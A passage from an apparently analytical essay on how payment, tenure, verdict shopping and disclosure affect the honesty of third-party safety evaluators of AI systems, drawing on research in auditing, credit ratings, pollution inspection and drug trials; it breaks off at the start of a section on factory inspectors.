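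| Arrangement | Chance the version is safe after a published pass | Chance it is unsafe after a published adverse finding |
|---|---|---|
| One unpaid evaluator | 95% | 80% |
| Paid evaluator who suppresses half of adverse findings | 87% | 80% |
| Three honest evaluators, developer publishes a pass if it gets any | 89% | Over 99% |
| Paid evaluator who leans towards the client | 92% | 89% |

An adverse finding from a paid evaluator who leans toward the developer is stronger evidence of a problem than one from an unpaid evaluator, because only a fairly clear problem would lead the paid evaluator to report it. If the developer can choose which of three evaluators' verdicts to publish, it has to publish bad news only when all three find a problem.

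Knowing how many evaluators the developer hired can reverse the reader's conclusion. If the hospital learns that the developer hired three and publishes every pass it gets, a single published pass means that the other two evaluators found problems. The chance that the version is safe then falls from 89% to about 7%.

### When adverse findings lose weight too

An adverse finding keeps its full weight only if suppression removes the same share of true and false alarms. Suppose the developer tolerates only minor criticism, so the paid evaluator suppresses every serious finding. Of the unpaid evaluator's 160 adverse findings on unsafe versions, 100 are serious and 60 minor. Of its 40 on safe versions, 8 are serious and 32 minor. The paid evaluator therefore publishes adverse findings on 60 unsafe and 32 safe versions, and the chance that a version with a published adverse finding is unsafe drops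 from 80% to 65%. A version that passes has an 85% chance of being safe.

The loss affects readers who see only the overall verdict. A reader who sees that a finding is minor should put the probability at 65% whether or not the evaluator was paid.

Softening has the opposite effect. If the paid evaluator rewrites every serious finding as a minor one, its "minor" findings cover all 160 unsafe versions and all 40 safe ones, so the chance that a version with a minor finding is unsafe rises back to 80%. Mild criticism from an evaluator under pressure can deserve more concern than the same words from one that isn't under pressure.

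A paid evaluator might also publish a few harmless complaints to look independent. If it can find such complaints in any version, safe or not, they are no evidence of whether a version is safe. Some changes that a developer requests improve the report. If the developer proves that certain findings are false alarms, and the evaluator withdraws only those, both its passes and its remaining adverse findings become more reliable. So a reader needs to know both that a finding was withdrawn and why.

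### Five passes in a row

So far we have assumed that the reader knows how much the evaluator suppresses. Usually the reader has to infer it from the evaluator's behaviour over several versions.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an evaluator is honest and a 50% chance that it never reports problems, and each version has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An honest evaluator with the error rates above passes 80% of versions overall, so it would pass five in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An evaluator that never reports problems would always pass all five. Five straight passes therefore raise the chance that the evaluator never reports problems from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%.

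Each successive pass is weaker evidence of safety. The first raises belief in the tested version's safety to 87%, but a sixth in a row raises it only to 83%. One adverse finding would rule out the possibility that the evaluator is the type that never reports problems, and a later pass would then raise belief to 95%.

An innocent explanation for the same record is that the developer is reliably careful. Suppose the developer is equally likely to be ordinary, with 20% of its versions unsafe, or careful, with 2% unsafe. Suppose also that the evaluator is equally likely to be honest or to never report problems, so each of the four combinations starts at 25%. An honest evaluator would have about a 71% chance of passing all five versions from a careful developer. After five passes, the chance that the evaluator never reports problems is 66%, and the chance that the developer is careful is 56%.

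The five passes raise the chance that the next version is safe only from 89% to 90%. They would have raised it to 92% if the reader had known that the evaluator was honest.

Outside evidence about the old versions can settle which explanation is right, but more passes won't. In the earlier, simpler case with an ordinary developer, the suspicion stood at 75%. If later incidents prove that one of the five versions was unsafe, it rises to 92%. If thorough later testing proves that all five were safe, it falls to 56%, since an honest evaluator would have passed most of them anyway. Someone could also plant a known flaw in a test version and see whether the evaluator reports it.

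### Finding a problem and reporting it

These calculations assume the evaluator is honest. Economists have tried to explain when honesty is profitable for an evaluator. Most of this work concerns company auditors and the credit rating agencies that judge how likely a borrower is to default. Both usually collect their fees from the firms they assess.

Linda DeAngelo (1981) defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. It is the product of two probabilities:

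quality = P(discovers the breach) × P(reports it after discovering it)

Longer tenure may make evaluators better at discovering problems but less likely to report them. A veteran who discovers 90% of problems and reports 60% of those has a quality of 54%, while a newcomer who discovers 70% and reports 90% of those has a quality of 63%. Because quality is the product of the discovery and reporting rates, technical skill alone doesn't guarantee a good evaluator.

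DeAngelo's explanation of why reporting might suffer starts with the cost of getting to know a client. Suppose an evaluator's first job for a developer costs 130, including 30 to learn the system. A rival would also have to spend that 30, and switching evaluators would cost the developer another 50 in staff time. The incumbent can therefore charge up to 80 more than its costs over the following years before a rival becomes cheaper. Evaluators expect this, so they compete for the first contract by bidding as low as 50, 80 below cost.

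The 80 an evaluator still expects to earn is what tempts it to play down a problem. A very low first fee can look like a bribe from the evaluator to the developer, but by the time the evaluator finds a problem, the money it gave up is gone whatever it reports. DeAngelo's argument depends on a real learning cost, and early critics objected that nobody had shown a significant one in auditing.

Having other clients can counteract the temptation to hide a problem. Suppose that reporting a problem always ends the contract, and that hiding it has a 20% chance of exposure, after which every client leaves. If the evaluator has n clients, each worth 80 in expected future profits, hiding the problem costs 0.2 × 80n, or 16n, on average. Reporting it costs 80, which is less only if the evaluator has more than five clients. More generally, reporting costs less than hiding when the client's share of the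 evaluator's expected future profits is smaller than the chance of exposure. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more reliable because they have more to lose.

Few companies build frontier AI models, so an evaluator that specialises in them can't spread its income over dozens of clients as an audit firm can. The calculation also applies to an unpaid evaluator who would lose future access after an adverse report, though access is harder to value than a fee. The calculation leaves out professional pride and the wish to prevent harm, which probably matter a good deal to people who chose this work.

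### Credibility as something to spend

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, explains why a long honest record may not be enough to resolve these worries. An adviser repeatedly reports facts to a listener, who doesn't know whether the adviser is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each round, the listener finds out whether the report was true. An enemy who lies once loses the listener's trust for good, so the enemy does better to act like a friend until a lie is valuable enough to justify losing that trust.

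Suppose an enemy could gain 1 by lying about any one of the first four versions of a system and 10 by lying about the fifth. Lying early would gain 1 but forfeit the 10, so the enemy reports truthfully on the first four versions and lies about the fifth. A friend would also report truthfully on the first four, so a reader who checks those reports and finds them correct learns nothing about whether the evaluator is a friend or an enemy.

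This weakens the case for track records based on the error model. Four verified verdicts are good evidence of skill, and of honesty when little was at stake. They are much weaker evidence about a release that the developer's revenue depends on, unless some of the earlier verdicts were also costly to the developer. Sobel's theory also justifies long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because both friends and enemies report accurately as long as future trust is worth more to them than a lie today.

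The argument holds only if the listener learns the truth after each round. In AI evaluation the listener often doesn't, and an opportunist can then lie from the start.

### When reputation disciplines a rater

Rating agencies have long argued that inflating ratings would hurt them because their business depends on their reputation. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that argument in a formal model. In the model, investors don't know whether a single agency is committed to the truth or only maximises its profit, and they revise their opinion as they see how the investments it rated perform.

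In this model, reputation keeps the profit-maximising agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. It may then alternate between reporting accurately to rebuild trust and exploiting that trust to inflate ratings.

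A likely reason that the best reputation produces the worst behaviour is that people forgive a trusted agency more easily. Of the two types of evaluator described earlier, the honest one misses 20% of unsafe versions and the other passes them all. If a version that passed turns out to be unsafe, a reader who was 95% sure that the evaluator was honest becomes 79% sure, because an honest mistake still seems the more likely explanation. A reader who was only 50% sure becomes 17% sure, which is about twice as large a drop.

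Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) point out in *The Credit Ratings Game* that Mathis and colleagues model only a monopolist, so their result can't show what competition would do. Their result also depends on failures coming to light. Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, finds that when nobody can ever verify ratings, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows, however often the game repeats. Full disclosure becomes possible if investors can verify ratings some of the time. For AI, this suggests giving paid evaluators more weight on questions where a wrong answer would soon become obvious, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, than on whether the model would conceal its goals.

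The value of a reputation also changes over time. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, it depends on fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. Rating agencies in their model are more likely to issue less accurate ratings in a boom, though the effect can be weaker if economic conditions tend to persist. An AI evaluator would face similar incentives when paid work is plentiful and there are few visible incidents.

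### Clients who shop for a verdict

The agencies in Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, by contrast, issue unbiased forecasts. The bias in published ratings comes entirely from issuers, the sellers of the investments, who can collect several ratings and publish the best. The investors are naive, in that they don't correct for the ratings they never see.

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became inflated only shortly before the financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute this timing to the growing complexity of the investments being rated. Honest agencies give a simple investment nearly the same rating, so an issuer gains little by shopping around. Their ratings differ more for a complex investment, and the highest one is further from the truth.

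Under the error model from the previous section, if three independent evaluators score a system's risk with an error SD of 7.2 points, the lowest score will be about 6.1 points too low on average, even though no evaluator is biased. If the next version is harder to judge and the SD doubles, the lowest score will be about 12.2 points too low. Overlap usually makes a panel less useful, but here it reduces the error in the lowest score. If the evaluators' errors correlate at 0.6, their scores differ less, and the lowest is only about 3.9 points too low at the original SD.

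The meaning of a pass can also depend on the order in which the client approached evaluators. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers may try a strict certifier first if they can hide a failure, and presumably turn to a more lenient one afterwards. A pass from a lenient evaluator may then be a sign that a stricter one has already refused to give one.

Bolton and colleagues' own model combines ratings shopping with dishonest agencies. Half of all investments are good and never default, while bad ones default with some probability. The agency announces its fee, examines the investment, receives an imperfect signal of its quality, and proposes a good or bad rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, while sophisticated ones understand the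 agency's incentives.

In a simplified case, 100 investors can each buy one unit. Without a rating, all of them will pay 26. With a good rating, the issuer can raise the price to 40. Trusting investors will pay it, but sophisticated investors who expect the rating to be inflated still value the unit at 26 and don't buy. If 90 investors are trusting, an inflated rating raises the issuer's income from 2,600 to 3,600, so the agency can charge up to 1,000 for it. If 80 are trusting, the agency can charge only up to 600.

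The agency weighs this against the loss of its reputation, say 2,000 in future profits. Its signal is right 90% of the time and bad investments default half the time, so after a bad signal the chance of default is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and the expected cost of lying is 900. The agency therefore inflates the rating when 90 investors are trusting and reports truthfully when 80 are. A better test has mixed effects because it raises both the chance of exposure and the price of a good rating.

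Two further results are directly relevant to AI evaluators. A rating agency is more prone to inflate ratings for an important client, such as one who returns often or brings larger deals, so an evaluator may be most reluctant to offend the developer it has followed longest. Two competing agencies also often leave the market worse off than one, even though two ratings could contain more information, because the issuer can publish only the more favorable rating. In an extended version of the model, where the agencies' future profits determine the value of their reputation, the market is always better off with one agency.

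The model assumes that after a default, investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption "somewhat extreme". It would be more extreme for AI systems, since evaluators can usually blame a missed danger on brief access or on a test that the system outgrew. The expected penalty for lying would then be lower than in the model.

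Harold Cole and Thomas Cooley consider much of the regulatory concern about issuers paying for ratings "a distraction", according to NYU Stern's *Investors also liked those triple-A ratings*. They note that investors saw the agencies as trusted arbiters for decades. That history counts against the idea that payment always corrupts a verdict. It is less reassuring when the product is complex, the client can shop around and many readers take the result on trust, the conditions in which Bolton and colleagues expect trouble.

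In their model, paying the agency in advance, whatever it concludes, removes its incentive to inflate ratings. The issuer could still hide a bad rating, so it would also have to disclose every rating it requested. Even then, an agency paid the same fee for any rating has less reason to invest in accurate methods or look hard for problems. In DeAngelo's terms, advance payment makes the agency more likely to report a breach but possibly less likely to discover one.

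## Experiments on who pays the assessor

Bolton and colleagues' remedy for inflated ratings was to pay the rater in advance, whatever it concludes. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large two-year trial of a similar arrangement for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly chose which industrial plants would stop picking and paying their own auditors. Independent agencies then repeated some of the measurements, so the researchers could see how far the auditors' reports departed from the truth.

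### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays a certified auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Auditors need recertification every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report.

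Audit prices were a sign that the rules weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The usual system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

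1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

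Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the usual system to repeat the auditors' measurements. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Auditors apparently invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. They also reported such figures for some very clean plants, perhaps because this cost less than documenting a low reading.

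Across all pollutants, the new terms removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance:

| | Plant picks and pays its auditor | Random assignment, central pay and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, by repeat measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Most that a reported pass could be worth | 66% | 92% |

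The last row follows from the first two. Even if auditors in the usual system reported every compliant reading correctly, only 56 of every 85 reported passes (66%) could be true. The regulator therefore learned very little from a pass, since 56% of readings were within the limit anyway. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's readings would sometimes differ from repeat measurements, but the differences should go in both directions.

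Plants with the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punishes violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was below half the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few control plants had extreme readings. Capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

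### Which part of the package worked

Many audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of terms and found that the firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants with the new terms. So better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. These firms could measure pollution properly, and they did so more often when the terms rewarded it.

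A firm's good record at the plants with the new terms would have been a poor guide to its reports for plants that paid it directly. Similarly, an AI evaluator's accurate work for a government is weaker evidence about its work for a developer that can drop it.

The experiment can't show how much difference the payer alone made, because random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements were introduced together, and the fee nearly doubled as well. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If nobody repeats the measurements, the plant can pay the auditor on the side. If the fee is below the cost of an audit, the auditor has to skip readings. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

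A higher fee alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Taking the readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, and the new terms paid only about 21,000 more than the usual price. The auditor could also have skipped the readings and kept the extra money.

There is some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the plants with the new terms fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the other plants showed no jump. However, the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that checks work on their own: after a surprise visit to one of its ordinary clients, a firm reported more accurately at plants in the usual system.

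The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that pooled funding makes AI evaluation honest. A developer who paid into a pool but still picked its evaluator would keep the power that random assignment removed in Gujarat. The repeat visits also relied on a measurement that a second team could make with the same equipment within days. A second team could check an AI evaluator's test scores in this way, but mostly couldn't check its opinion of a safety argument.

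The Gujarat scheme assigned auditors afresh each year. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better where auditors need time to learn a client, as in financial auditing. AI evaluation is probably similar. A longer assignment would let an evaluator build up knowledge over several versions without depending on the developer to renew its contract.

### Bias that the assessor believes

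A bonus for accuracy may do less to correct an assessor who sincerely believes a biased judgement than an auditor who knowingly reports a made-up reading. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set a client's interests aside when they have a reason to.

Their first experiment used 130 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, who each read five hypothetical cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest read that they were working for a potential investor in the company. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

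That gap is modest, and a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items, fell just short of statistical significance. But the groups' instructions differed in only one detail, and there was no real client or fee. The participants also had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

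In a second experiment, which added real money, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an agent for each. The agents first reported openly to their clients. They then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Even so, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

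Some agents earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped for future business from the client. The type of pay did not significantly affect the private valuations, and Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to a client influences private beliefs more than money does. The evidence that accountability influences beliefs is much firmer than the evidence that it matters more than money. The experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

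The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, where every agent earned the same flat fee, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. Agents who never met their client seemed about $2 million less biased than the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

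These agents argued for a client before trying to be neutral, which AI evaluators do not normally do. The closest parallel is an evaluator who also advises the developer or sells it other services, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists solely to assess offenders. The experts read the same offenders' files and scored each offender's risk on two widely used instruments. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

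*Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that the deception was necessary because lawyers in real cases seek out experts they expect to agree with them. A gap between the two sides' experts could therefore come entirely from the lawyers' choices, like the developer's choice of evaluator in the previous section. In the experiment, the experts' views did not determine which side they were on, but those who thought they were working for the prosecution still tended to give higher risk scores.

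The largest gap between the sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert rated that offender as riskier than about 80% of the defence experts did. But that gap is between two opposing sides, and an AI developer is only one side. If both sides biased their experts equally, each side's average score was at most about 0.4 standard deviations from neutral. In the earlier invented scoring example, where a judgement's error has an SD of 7.2 points, that would be about 3 points out of 100. A bias of that size could change the result for a version close to a threshold, but it wouldn't make a plainly dangerous system look safe.

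Afterwards, the researchers sent the experts their scores so they could compare them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still didn't see the bias in themselves. The forensic psychologist Randy Otto, commenting on the field, described the usual attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". An evaluator's sincere assurance that a fee made no difference is therefore weak evidence, since biased and unbiased evaluators would probably both give it.

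Better incentives removed most of the false reports in Gujarat, while a bonus for accuracy left a large bias in the valuation experiments. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the settings differed. The auditors' livelihoods depended on their contract terms, while the agents stood to gain $3. An auditor who wanted to be accurate only had to take the reading, but the agents had to make a judgement that no instrument could settle. The agents also kept their client throughout, while the Gujarat auditors no longer owed their jobs to the plant. For AI evaluations, better contract terms will probably do more to correct misreported test scores than to correct expert opinions.

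### Telling readers about the conflict

Disclosure is the easiest response to a conflict of interest, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from such conflicts includes it. METR's published statement about its ties to AI companies is an example of disclosure. The hope is that readers who know about a conflict will discount the judgement, and that advisers will be more careful when readers know.

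*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount advice from biased advisers too little, even when they know about the conflict of interest. It also found that disclosure can make the advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel justified in giving biased advice because the listener has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined these two mechanisms in separate studies.

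Disclosure can therefore make a reader more sceptical and still leave them further from the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paid evaluator scores a system's risk 8 points too low, and that a reader who doesn't know about the fee accepts the score and so is also 8 points too low. After disclosure, the evaluator scores the risk 14 points too low and the reader adds back 4, which leaves the reader 10 points too low. Disclosure would help this reader only if they added back more than 6 points, the amount by which the evaluator's understatement grew.

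Not every experiment has found such harm. Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Some researchers report that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the perverse effects. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A reader who knows that somebody is lying can ignore them, but a fee from a client suggests only that a judgement might be biased, by an unknown amount. The objection is reasonable, though Cain is defending his own earlier findings.

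Deliberate exaggeration after disclosure is probably less common among AI evaluators than among advisers in laboratory experiments, because evaluators have reputations to lose. The other finding seems more likely to carry over, since a reader told only that "the developer funded this evaluation" can't tell how many points to add back. The reader would learn more from the terms of the contract, such as whether the developer could edit or withhold the report.

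### Do readers discount industry money?

Doctors face the same problem when they read about a drug trial that the manufacturer funded. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) gives the number studied as 269, presumably those who replied.

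The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, through features such as blinding, sample size and the number of patients who dropped out. They separately varied the funding disclosure. The doctors noticed the differences in rigour and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a stronger trial, but less willing if a drug company had funded the trial. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, according to the summary from NEJM, which published the study. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down industry-funded research by similar amounts whether the trial was strong or weak.

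Two later European experiments did not find this discount:

- Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each from a set of 75 real industry-funded trials. Naming the funder changed the doctors' confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points out of 10, in the direction of more trust. Naming the authors' conflicts as well lowered it by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure. Either difference could be chance, and the researchers had planned the study to detect only a large effect.
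- Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. The average credibility rating was 4.64 out of 10 with a disclosure of industry funding and 4.76 without one. The results make a discount of more than about half a point unlikely.

When Tijdink and colleagues asked them directly, the Dutch psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. But they apparently didn't apply that belief to the summary they were given.

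The studies' designs may explain much of the disagreement. The American doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers wanted to learn how funding disclosures affect readers, so they had good reason to look at the funding line. The French and Dutch doctors didn't know the aim. They also read only one summary each, while the Americans read three and could compare them. The hospital in the invented case at the start can compare a paid report with an unpaid one, much as the American doctors could compare summaries. A busy reader who sees a single evaluation in a system card is more like the European doctors, and may overlook the funding.

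Opinions differ on whether the American doctors were right to discount trials because of their funding. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, Kesselheim and colleagues worried that the doctors had marked down even large and well-designed trials. They thought that rigour, not funding disclosure, should be a main factor in a trial's credibility. But the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills called a healthy dose of scepticism well justified.

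Some discount for industry-funded studies seems fair. Tijdink and colleagues regard it as firmly established that these studies report positive results more often than others, and that companies leave negative ones unpublished. A reader who judges only the rigour of a published trial will miss this selection, because a summary can show that the trial was randomised and blinded but not that the company ran two others and didn't publish them.

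But the discount should shrink as trials get larger and more precise, because selection distorts results less when those results vary less by chance, as in the earlier example of three honest evaluators. It shouldn't disappear, because a company can still choose a weak comparison drug or a flattering outcome measure.

Kesselheim and colleagues report that the American doctors also rated a trial's methods as less rigorous when industry had paid for it. That looks like a mistake when the summary described the methods in full. A reader who accepts that a trial was blinded can still doubt that it was the only one run.

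Funding should also lower trust in good news much more than in bad news, as it should with paid evaluators. The Dutch experiment tested for this difference and found no sign of it. The psychiatrists trusted positive results less than negative ones, by 0.81 points, but the gap was about as large when the summary named no company.

None of these experiments used AI evaluations, so they don't show how far a hospital or a regulator would discount a verdict that the developer had paid for. Researchers could test this with few changes to the Dutch design by giving readers the same evaluation summary with different funding lines and favourable or adverse verdicts, without telling them the aim. In a further version, they could tell some readers whether the evaluator had the right to publish without the developer's approval, and measure whether those readers gave that more weight than the fee.

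## Records from company auditing, factory inspection, credit ratings and drug trials

Even the Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, too short to show what happens when an assessor returns to the same client for a decade. Company auditors and rating agencies have often done so, and factory inspections and drug trials add thousands of cases where the source of funding varied. But assessors in these records were hardly ever assigned at random, so each comparison has at least one rival explanation.

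### Knowledge or leniency

An auditor who has served a company for years knows how it makes its money and where its accounts tend to go wrong, so audits might improve with tenure. But the auditor may also grow fond of the managers, adopt their view of borderline cases and come to rely on the fee, which would make audits worse. DeAngelo separates discovering problems from reporting them, and the same auditor could become better at the first and less willing to do the second. Most records show only the net result.

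For audit firms, the net result mostly favours long tenure. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) compared clients of the Big 6, then the largest accounting firms, matched by industry and size. By two indirect measures, financial reports were of lower quality when the auditor had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. The study found no decline after nine years or more.

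Many researchers in this field measure quality by accruals, the entries for money a company has earned or owes but that hasn't changed hands yet. Managers have to estimate many of these, such as how many customers will never pay. If accruals are unusually large for a company's circumstances, the managers may have distorted the figures and the auditor may have allowed it. Longer tenure generally goes with better reporting by this measure too, after adjusting for a company's age, size, cash flow and industry growth.

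*Auditor Tenure and Quality of Financial Reporting* accepts that pattern as the usual finding but reports that the link between tenure and quality reverses for clients who expose the auditor to a higher risk of lawsuits. It measures quality by the downward bias in reported earnings, which arises because auditors want to limit what a mistake could cost them. Long acquaintance therefore doesn't always push assessors towards leniency, and it may go with too much caution when missing a problem is expensive for them.

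Audit failures are a cruder measure than accruals, and they also suggest that auditors do better after more years with a client. Nick Hullah, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, sent an Australian parliamentary committee a summary of research that found failures concentrated in the first years of an engagement, contrary to what regulators feared. Deloitte had an interest in keeping its long-standing clients, and so in citing that research, but the result is consistent with the others.

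None of this proves that auditors get better with practice, because companies and auditors choose each other. In an invented example, 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones all start with new auditors. The careful ones never switch, while half of the remaining careless ones leave their auditor every three years. After nine years, the original auditors still serve all 100 careful companies but only about 12 careless ones. Long tenure is now associated with good accounts, even though no auditor has learned anything. Adjusting for size and industry doesn't solve this, because the data don't record how careful a company is.

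The same sorting could happen in AI. A developer with little to hide can risk keeping a demanding evaluator for years, but a less careful developer might keep an evaluator just as long because the evaluator is easy to satisfy.

### The firm and the person

An audit firm can keep a client for thirty years while the lead partner, who is in charge of the audit, changes every few years. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, studied these partners using Australian data from before partner rotation was mandatory. One of their three measures was how often auditors of financially distressed companies issued a going-concern opinion, a public warning that the company may not survive. Partners who had served a client longer were less likely to issue one.

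A going-concern opinion tests an auditor's willingness to report, since the auditor usually knows that the company is in trouble and the client badly wants to avoid the warning. But the fewer warnings that Carey and Simnett found under long-serving partners could also reflect better information, because a veteran partner may know that a rescue is on the way. To distinguish better information from reluctance to report, a researcher could check whether companies that got no warning failed more often under long-serving partners than under newer ones.

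When researchers apply the same measure to audit firms instead of partners, they can find the opposite result, with going-concern opinions becoming more frequent as the firm's tenure grows. One plausible reason is that the firm keeps the working papers, the software and the list of last year's errors when a partner leaves, while the friendships and the awkwardness of rejecting a figure approved a year ago go with the partner. Their incentives also differ, since one client may matter far more to a single partner's career than to a large firm.

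An AI evaluator that has "evaluated six versions" may therefore have kept its tests and logs throughout while different people led the work, or it may have had one person deal with the same team at the developer every time. The Australian result gives only a weak reason to trust the evaluator with changing leads more. Research on a large cross-section of US listed companies found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look afterwards. It also found that fees rose and audit hours fell over the term, which could reflect efficiency or complacency.

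Fixed term limits for audit partners reduce the sorting problem, because length of service determines when a partner leaves. In 2002, US law cut the maximum term for a lead partner from seven years to five. A 2014 European Union law goes further by requiring companies to change their whole audit firm after ten years. The US audit regulator tried to introduce a similar rule, but Congress blocked it in 2013.

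Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, found that audits in China were of higher quality in the years immediately surrounding a forced change of audit partner. They used data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. These data are unusually good because they show what the auditor caught, while most researchers see only the published accounts.

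A newcomer's fresh perspective can explain only improvement that comes after the change. Improvement in the years before is more likely due to what Lennox and colleagues call a peer review effect. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon go through the files has good reason to leave them in order. If this is the cause, part of the benefit comes from expecting a review, and an AI evaluator might get that part without being replaced, by having someone else review its records.

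Adjustments are also ambiguous, because a new partner who doesn't understand the client might demand needless corrections, and auditors make more corrections whenever the client makes more mistakes. The longer-term benefit also depends on the old partner staying away. In China a partner may return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners returned more often when the company had faced larger adjustments just before the two years ran out, and that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably.

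Two decades of research have not settled the argument. In *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025) examine 25,756 company-years of Australian data from 2004 to 2023 and describe the earlier evidence on mandatory partner rotation as mixed. The evidence that new audit firms do worse audits looks stronger than the evidence that long-serving partners do.

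### Returning inspectors in supplier factories

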